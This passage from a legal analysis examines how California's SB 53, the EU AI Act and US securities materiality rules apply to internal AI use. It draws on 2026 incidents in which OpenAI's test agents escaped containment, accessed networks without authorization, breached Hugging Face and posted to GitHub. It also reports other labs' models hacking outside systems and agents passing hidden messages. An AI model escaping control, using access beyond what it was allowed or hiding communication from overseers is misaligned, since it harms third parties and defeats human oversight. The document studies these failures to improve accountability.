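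This definition does not require injury, and the word "could" extends it to some near misses. It clearly covers the breach of Hugging Face. But because it is limited to third parties, it would not cover the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, and probably not the unauthorized internet access in May. Both were signs that OpenAI was losing control of an internal model.

The request for monitoring addresses OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software on the tests behind the breach. The software checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it already covered most internal use of OpenAI's coding agents. OpenAI later concluded that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, monitoring informs only the developer unless the law also requires a report of the findings.

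In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, one expert suggests that the changes could also benefit OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors and so protecting its lead. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards require substantial engineering work and delay research. A wider duty to report incidents would probably burden competitors less than new security requirements would.

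### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed other incidents involving its models. On July 20, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it said another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model. It has also acknowledged that its models used a few exposed accounts on outside services during other tests.

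Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Meta also disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these events. It also did not cover a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, but Reuters reported the company's connection to it.

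Several developers had similar failures, so the gap in the law is unlikely to be limited to one company's unusual habits. But the number of disclosures is a poor measure of which developer is safest, because a company that looks hard for such incidents and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of violating a different part of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In its first complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, the group alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk.

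A second complaint, in September, bears more directly on the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes a framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself, or GPT-6 Astra.

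OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older document does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's answer therefore does not resolve the main complaint, at least if the May framework promised what Forlini describes.

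The Midas Project could check only released models, because OpenAI publishes no safety reports on unreleased ones. If "each new model" includes unreleased models, OpenAI was also obliged to assess Internal Model 1, which posed the greater danger in July. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI did so.

### The attorneys general and the lawsuit

State attorneys general relied on general consumer law to investigate the breach. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued a subpoena on August 24 to find out whether OpenAI had violated the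 state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI responded that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit makes two main claims, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business practices, by failing to contain its agents and by deceiving the public about the incidents. The second is that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. Smalley mentions no claim under SB 53.

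Bonta argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed such signs, but it attributes the lack of response to weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings. The court must decide whether that amounts to an unfair practice.

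The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure OpenAI had not published. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of these incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It argued that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators.

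Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, return money that people and organizations lost because of them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court may count them differently. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the money.

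### What came out through legal duties

As far as published accounts show, no law required OpenAI to tell the public about the breach. Merken and Scarcella found no general duty in the United States to disclose dangerous AI behavior that has not caused concrete harm. Federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. Every state also requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, and Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties "as required". Neither kind of rule is designed to reveal that a developer has lost control of a model.

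| What became public | Date in 2026 | How |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents of unknown origin broke into Hugging Face | July 16 | Announcement by the victim |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | July 21 | Voluntary statement by OpenAI |
| The main model was an internal prototype | July 28 | Voluntary update by OpenAI |
| A team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May | August 26 | Voluntary report by OpenAI |
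| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California alleges | November 16 | Lawsuit after a state investigation |

Only the last item came to light through the state's legal powers, and those were powers to investigate a known incident. Bonta had a reason to ask about other losses of control because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already disclosed the breach. If the allegation is correct, a duty to report any loss of control during testing would have produced more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone. A state office could handle that many, but it would need a way to identify the serious ones.

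Reporting the breach to the state would not by itself have informed the public, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. It might not have helped Hugging Face either, because the law does not require a developer to warn the victim. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions while the attacker's identity was still unknown. A smaller company might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had more freedom to decide whether to disclose it.

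OpenAI also set the limits of the independent investigation. It gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although its own staff had noticed problems in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The lawsuit may be the only way to learn what OpenAI's managers knew in late May and why they let the tests continue.

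## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no provision specifically for internal use, so it is unclear whether these duties apply to a model used only inside the company. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties and contains the EU's closest equivalent to a materiality test for internal use.

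### Placing on the market and putting into service

The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let people use it. The Act covers a system once its developer places it on the market or "puts it into service", which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union. A coding agent that a laboratory gives to engineers in its Paris office fits this definition well. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, found nothing in the Act's definition of a system that excludes internal systems.

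But the duties on severe risks and serious incidents apply to general-purpose models, and the Act covers a model only when its developer places it on the market. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. In ordinary English, a company that gives a model to its own engineers has not put it on a market. Pistillo suggests a wider reading, because the Commission's general guide to product rules takes commercial activity to mean any business-related context. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning and leaves little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The legislators used both terms for systems but only the first for models, so they presumably intended a difference.

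### Recital 97 and internal processes

A better argument for coverage comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal uses involve a system, since an agent needs access to code, computing power and tools before it can do much. Pistillo therefore concludes that the Act covers most internal use. The opposite reading would also be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not those built on frontier models.

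Recital 97 contains an exemption, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply "in any case" when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption overrides the recital's rule on models built into systems.

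According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model in internal processes counts as placing it on the market if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission will enforce the Act according to this interpretation, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

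Coverage therefore depends largely on the word "essential", which a developer will interpret first. Google could argue that a model is not essential even if it writes most of the company's new code, because engineers could still write the code by hand. The Commission could reply that Google could no longer deliver its products on schedule without the model. A model that generates training data for a commercial chatbot also has a fairly direct link to a product. The link is weaker for a model that only runs experiments, even if those experiments shape every later product. A model that screens job applicants affects people's rights, so it would probably fall under the Act regardless of how much the company's products depended on it.

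In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article prompted by the breach of Hugging Face, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. This is generally sound advice, but Internal Model 1, the main model behind the breach, is one of the harder cases because OpenAI described it as a research prototype, not as a tool that any product depended on.

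The Act also requires a link to the EU. Pistillo thinks that access by staff in a European office may be enough, and that a system may also qualify if its output is produced elsewhere but used in the EU. It is unclear how courts will interpret phrases such as "in the Union". An American developer might try to avoid the Act by withholding an internal model from its European staff, but it would find it harder to keep the model's research results from them.

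### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and uses it for that "sole purpose". A general-purpose model that also writes product code or answers employees' questions is not used solely for research, so the exemption probably does not cover most frontier models. It might cover a model that a company trained only to automate AI research, depending on whether that research counts as scientific.

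The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a similar distinction, based on the scale and purpose of the work, from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a model that makes a company's training runs more efficient.

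Pistillo acknowledges problems with this analogy. Scale is an unreliable guide because some pure science projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. So is purpose, because a model might discover a general learning method that later becomes the basis of a product. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. If the Court followed the GDPR instead of REACH, much more automated AI research would be exempt.

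Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service. In Pistillo's view, this exemption ends when internal deployment begins, rather than at public release. That reading doesn't settle cases where testing and use overlap. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) exempted the work, unless it had already put the same system into service for another purpose.

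The Act's coverage is clearer for models that a developer also sells. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the main training on a large body of data) as the same model, starting when that run begins. A company that sells a model must therefore also manage the risks from the versions it keeps for its own staff. The code includes versions with few or no safeguards, such as helpful-only models. If Internal Model 1 came from the same pre-training run as an OpenAI product, the Commission could treat it as a version of that product.

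### The computation threshold and the two-week notice

The Act's strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", a class meant for those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

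The two-week notice period can start before training does. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate the total before a large pre-training run. If a company decides on March 1 to use 3 × 10^25 operations, its notice is due by March 15, even if the run begins in April. If it plans to use only 8 × 10^24, it owes no notice yet but must keep counting the operations it uses. If it later decides to add 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, the two weeks start once it can foresee passing the 10^25 threshold.

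A regulator could therefore learn of a new model months before any employee uses it. But the notice has to contain little more than the amount of computation and how the developer estimated it, and need not mention internal use. The Commission's FAQ also describes the duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that plans to keep a model in-house could argue that it doesn't have to give notice.

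A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the developer's safeguards as grounds for an exemption. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

The threshold of 10^25 operations may already be too low for its purpose. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement, printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

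### What the model report covers

Under the code, a developer must send a safety report on each model it places on the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. SB 53 has no requirement this specific for its summaries. The report must also explain how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and give the test results relevant to the model's risks. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions.

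However, the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and a developer that sends an interim version can sometimes take another 15 business days. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before release, the AI Office may learn about that use only afterward. If the developer never releases the model and the exemption for internal processes applies, the AI Office may get no report.

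Until the report arrives, the AI Office may have only the computation notice and the developer's safety framework, which the developer must complete within four weeks of the notice. Kwon and Casper identify this framework as the main document on internal systems, but it describes the company's approach only at a high level. The code also requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must keep records of these decisions but have to provide them only if the AI Office asks.

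### When the safety justification is "materially undermined"

A developer must state in its report why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, tool access or use. The code defines use to include the developer's own use, so a developer that moves a released model from tidying emails to writing training code could have to update its report, even if nothing changed for customers.

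This design has two advantages over SB 53. It compares the model with the justification already on file, so a series of small changes should eventually count as material. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For example, a developer might write that the risk is acceptable only while a person reviews every change the model makes to training code. If the developer later drops that review, it will find it hard to argue that doing so was immaterial. But a developer that wants few updates can write vague conditions, and the AI Office would have to notice and object.

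The deadline for updating the report is also weak for internal changes. A developer must update the report before it offers a deliberately changed model to customers, but if the change stays inside the company, the developer only has to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

The code also requires a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip this report if the model's capabilities, behavioral tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. If only the model's use has changed, the developer can still skip the report, so the AI Office would depend on the developer to recognize that change as material. The six-month schedule does not cover a more capable model that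 the developer keeps internal.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that the developer has already assessed or that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The new model must not score higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no "materially different" way for harm to occur. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the six-month reports, outside evaluations and published summaries.

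This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing product, but less sense for internal use. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one answers customers' questions and the other can edit the company's training code. The tests would not reveal this difference, though the developer should catch it when considering how harm could occur. The developer makes the judgment and must justify it in the model report, so the AI Office can at least check the reasoning.

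### Deadlines for serious incidents

The code's deadlines for a first report run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. They also apply when the developer suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
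| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These rules cover more of what happens inside a company than SB 53 does, because the theft of weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt. They would also fit the Hugging Face breach better. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. Even if Internal Model 1 fell outside the Act, the duty to report could have applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, also took part, provided OpenAI offered it in the EU. The agents' unauthorized internet access in May would have been harder to classify. The code uses the term "near miss" for an event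 that could have become a serious incident. A near miss can require a new risk assessment but not an incident report.

OpenAI could still dispute that the breach was a serious incident. PPC Land reported that the Commission's guidelines use the definition of the term in Article 3(49) of the Act. That article lists most of the harms in the table but not cybersecurity breaches as such, and under the code, the Act's definitions take precedence. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the harms listed in the article.

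### Who decides, and what the AI Office can enforce

The developer makes the first judgment at every step, but the AI Office has more ways to challenge it than California does.

| Question | Test | Check on the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act cover an internal model? | Essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights | Commission, then the Court of Justice |
| Must the developer notify the Commission? | More than 10^25 operations, reached or foreseen | Commission can designate the model and fine the developer |
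| Do the lighter rules apply? | No material increase in risk over an earlier model | Justification in the model report |
| Does the report need an update? | Safety justification "materially undermined" | Conditions that the developer listed in advance |
| Is an incident reportable? | Listed harm, with the model's involvement known or reasonably likely | AI Office can request information |

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the breach of Hugging Face. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models directly, order corrective measures, restrict or withdraw models from the EU market, and impose fines. The Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million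 per violation in California. Direct evaluation would be more useful than withdrawal for overseeing internal models, because they were never on the market. But the AI Office can evaluate a model only if the Act covers it and the office knows it exists. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Anthropic has signed the code, according to Mondaq. Google and OpenAI also signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It does not have to answer Measure 7.1's questions about internal use, though the Commission could ask for similar information.

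The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Addleshaw Goddard's (2026) list of the main changes does not include the computation threshold, the duty to notify or the treatment of internal use. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the Act covers an internal agent, the same office will supervise both the agent and the model behind it. A separate proposal to amend other digital laws, including the GDPR and the cybersecurity directive NIS2, was still before the legislators in July.

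## The investor test of materiality in US securities law

SB 53 relies on the word "material" without defining it. Since 1976, US securities law has treated a fact as material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. Courts have applied this test to mergers, drug side effects and misused personal data, so it is the obvious model for a general standard on internal AI use. But the test is based on what matters to people who own or trade a company's shares, and an AI accident could harm many people who do neither.

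### Materiality and the duty to speak

A company may lawfully keep quiet about a highly material fact unless a rule requires it to speak. Materiality determines which facts the rule covers, but it does not create the duty to disclose them. Securities law requires a company to send shareholders a proxy statement when it asks them to vote, to file a registration statement when it sells shares to the public, and to file regular reports if it is listed. Listed companies must also report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K.

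Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes a company's own statements misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote the rule under a 1934 law.

A law on internal AI use would need both a duty to report and a test for which uses must be reported. In the rule "Developers must report material internal uses every quarter", the words "must report" create the duty and "material" sets the test. A law that only defined material internal use would not require anyone to report it.

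### The reasonable shareholder and the "total mix"

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and placed five people on its ten-member board. The board then agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement recommending the deal.

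Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the statement left out. It did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that another National executive chaired the board's executive committee. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy National's shares later at a fixed price. Their market price was $5.25 each, but the statement omitted an investment bank's estimate that they were worth about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%.

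The appeals court ruled for Northway because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider these facts important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low, fearing that companies would face liability for trivial omissions and that nervous managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not change the vote. The Court also described this as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

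The total mix of information available to shareholders weakened Northway's case. The proxy statement had already disclosed National's 34% stake in TSC, its five directors on TSC's board and their jobs at National, so disclosing the two men's titles at TSC would have added less than it would have without that information. The Court held that none of the omissions it considered was material as a matter of law and left the question of materiality for trial.

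If the total mix standard were applied to internal AI use, a secretive company would have to disclose more than an open one. If a developer regularly publishes the share of its training code that agents merge without human review, a rise from 40% to 42% would add little to what readers know. But if a competitor has never published anything on the subject, a first figure of 42% could completely change readers' understanding of how that company works.

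The Court also considered what a company should do when it is unsure what a fact means. National and TSC argued that it was unclear who controlled TSC. The Court replied that omitting National's 34% stake and its five nominees on TSC's board would have made the proxy statement misleading whether or not National had control. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot tell whether its agents' hidden messages amount to deception should disclose the messages and explain its doubts.

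### Probability and magnitude

Most risks from internal AI use concern events that may never happen. The leading case on uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Managers at Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. Basic publicly denied three times during 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating, then accepted an offer of $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime, for about $20 to $30 a share, sued under Rule 10b-5.

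Basic wanted a bright-line rule under which merger talks became material only once the companies had agreed in principle on price and structure. Supporters argued that news of early talks could mislead investors because such talks often fail, that secrecy helps the negotiations, and that managers would know exactly when they had to disclose.

The Court rejected all three arguments. It thought investors could understand that a merger might fall through. It considered secrecy relevant to whether and when a company must speak, but not to whether a fact is important. On convenience, it reasoned that a rule in which a single fact always decides materiality will cover too much or too little.

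The Court also rejected the appeals court's view that Basic's denials had made the talks material, since a false statement about an insignificant fact does not make that fact significant. It adopted an approach from an earlier case, which balances the probability that an event will occur against its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations are evidence of probability, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude.

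The U.S. Supreme Court described this test as a balancing of probability and magnitude, though lawyers often describe it as multiplying the two. In a footnote, the Court quoted a 1977 advisory committee that thought it impossible to turn materiality into a numerical formula. The Court also agreed with a judge who called a small company's sale its "death" and thought an event that important could become material while still unlikely.

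Developers often cite trade secrets as a reason to set a high disclosure threshold. By the Court's logic, a trade secret may justify sending a report confidentially or delaying it, but it does not make the internal use less important. The idea that very large events matter even when they are unlikely also applies well to catastrophic risk.

The Court's objection to bright-line rules applies less strongly to a new duty to disclose internal AI use. The Court was interpreting a fraud rule meant to protect investors' decisions, so it had little freedom to choose a less accurate test because it was easier to apply. A legislature writing a new duty can make that choice, as California did when it set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

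### Scattered evidence and the 5% rule of thumb

Evidence that an internal model is dangerous may consist of a few odd episodes. Drug companies face a similar problem when they receive a few reports of side effects. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether a company can ignore such reports until they are statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain their number.

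Matrixx made Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Investors who sued the company alleged that it received reports from 1999 to 2004 of users losing their sense of smell (Liptak, 2011, *Supreme Court Rules Against Zicam Maker*). Matrixx did not disclose the reports. It described the business as "poised for growth", forecast revenue growth of 50% and later 80%, and called Zicam's main ingredient safe. The investors alleged that it already had evidence of a biological link between Zicam and the loss of smell, and had done no studies to disprove it (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2011).

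Matrixx argued that the reports were immaterial because they were too few to be statistically significant. Three federal appeals courts had taken that position in other drug cases, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, reasoning that such a rule would "artificially exclude" information that a reasonable investor would otherwise consider significant (*High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument*, 2011).

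The ruling does not require drug companies to disclose every report of an adverse event. US drug regulators recorded nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by National Law Review, and a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill anyway. A report is material only if something beyond its existence makes it so, such as "the source, content and context of the reports" (HBW Insight, 2011).

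It is sensible to judge warning signs from internal models by their content as well as their statistical significance. The two early signs at OpenAI in May 2026 would be weak statistical evidence among a vast number of runs, but they mattered because they showed that agents could communicate and could escape. A developer that waited for a statistically significant number of escapes would learn of the danger too late. But a duty to report every strange output would produce the avalanche of trivial information that the Court warned of in *TSC*.

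Many accountants treated an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it changed the relevant figure by less than 5%. In August 1999 the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, which accepted the 5% threshold as a first step in an analysis but not as a substitute for one. A smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, conceals an unlawful transaction or increases managers' pay.

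Bulletin 99 combines a bright-line rule with a standard, and a law on internal AI use could do the same. A numerical threshold would settle most ordinary cases, and a published list of circumstances would identify small uses that matter anyway. A model that only five engineers use would fall below most thresholds based on headcount, but the list could still make it reportable if the model could change the company's security settings without approval. However, the list would bring back some of the judgment that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

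### Silence, half-truths and hypothetical risks

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) illustrates the difference between materiality and the duty to disclose. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquid fuels, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulfur content of ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

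Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had been required to disclose the problem under the SEC's Item 303, which tells companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The appeals court held that breaking this rule was enough to support a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and half-truths, but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he doesn't mention it. The rule forbids omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so the Court reasoned that there must first be a statement. Congress had used broader words in section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving required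 facts out of a registration statement.

Investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b) to sue a company like Macquarie over silence alone, even when another rule, such as Item 303, required it to speak. They can still sue if the omission turns something the company said into a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303.

The Court said in a footnote in *Basic* that silence is not misleading without a duty to disclose. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticizes this statement as unnecessary to the decision and borrowed from a case about insider trading, which raises different problems (Langevoort 2025). His earlier paper *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort 2019) found that companies have no clear-cut duty to disclose the risk of a corporate disaster. Under the fraud rules, the duty arises only once a company has said enough about that kind of risk to make its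 silence misleading.

This gives companies a perverse incentive to say less about their internal AI use. If a listed developer announces, "Our engineers review the code that our models write," but its agents merge a tenth of the training code without review, the announcement may be a half-truth. A competitor that has the same practice but has announced nothing has nothing to correct. In *Matrixx*, the Court acknowledged that companies can limit what they must disclose by "controlling what they say to the market".

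SB 53 partly removes the option of staying silent because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Once a framework is public, a listed developer has made statements about how it manages internal risks, and investors might argue that an omission made those statements misleading. They would still have to show that the omitted fact was material to investors and that the framework was connected closely enough with trading in the company's shares.

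The litigation over Facebook (now Meta) and Cambridge Analytica concerned a more common kind of half-truth. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could improperly obtain users' data and that this could damage its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. They sued after press reports of the misuse appeared in 2018 and the share price fell.

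In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let this part of the case go ahead. It held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when the event has already happened, even if the company does not yet know that the event will hurt its business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it that month without deciding the question, so the ruling still binds federal trial courts in California, where Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

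Under this ruling, a listed AI developer may mislead investors if its annual report warns that its models "could" escape from test environments when they have already done so. The developer could avoid this problem by dropping the warning, unless another rule requires it. The escape would also have to be material to an investor, which is far from certain when it costs the company little.

### Harm to investors and harm to others

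Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives an internal agent broad access to its network and estimates a 2% chance that the agent will cause $10 billion in harm, mostly to outsiders. The expected harm is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. Even if the company had to pay for all of it, that would be 0.02% of its value, less than its share price might move in a few minutes of ordinary trading. A reasonable investor may therefore not care about the risk, although the people who could suffer the $10 billion in harm would.

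The example favors the investor test by assuming that the company pays for all the harm. Victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, or may settle for less. If they recovered a tenth of their losses, the expected cost to the company would be $20 million, or 0.002% of its value.

A developer's size also distorts the comparison. SB 53 treats $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, but even a certain loss of that amount is 0.1% of the trillion-dollar company's value. By this arithmetic, a larger developer can cause more harm before the harm becomes material, although the largest developers are the most likely to run powerful models at scale.

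At a small developer the problem is limited liability. If a company worth $2 billion ran the same risk, shareholders could lose at most the $2 billion that their shares are worth, and the other $8 billion would fall on somebody else. Their expected loss is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is 2% of the company's value. In general, if *p* is the probability of the event, *M* the harm and *V* the value of the company, the expected loss as a share of that value is at most

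*p* × min(*M*, *V*) / *V*

This can never exceed *p*, the event's probability. Under a 5% cutoff, an event with a probability below 5% would therefore never be material, even if it destroyed the company and killed thousands of people. Courts would not apply such a cutoff, because *Basic* lets them give extra weight to the "death" of a company, but that extra weight would not account for the deaths of other people.

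An investor might care about an AI accident for reasons beyond compensation. Customers could leave, regulators could suspend a model, and a delay to the next release could cost more than the damage itself. If those losses added $50 billion in the trillion-dollar example, the expected cost would rise to 2% of $60 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is still only 0.12% of the company's value. Under Bulletin 99's approach, illegal conduct would also count toward materiality, however small the sum.

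Another reply is that many people invest through funds that own shares in thousands of companies. These investors would bear some of the harm that one company's agent does to others, so a reasonable investor among them might want to know about it. The argument makes economic sense, but it fits poorly with *Basic*, which measures magnitude against the company's own activity. It also leaves out harm to people that doesn't affect share prices.

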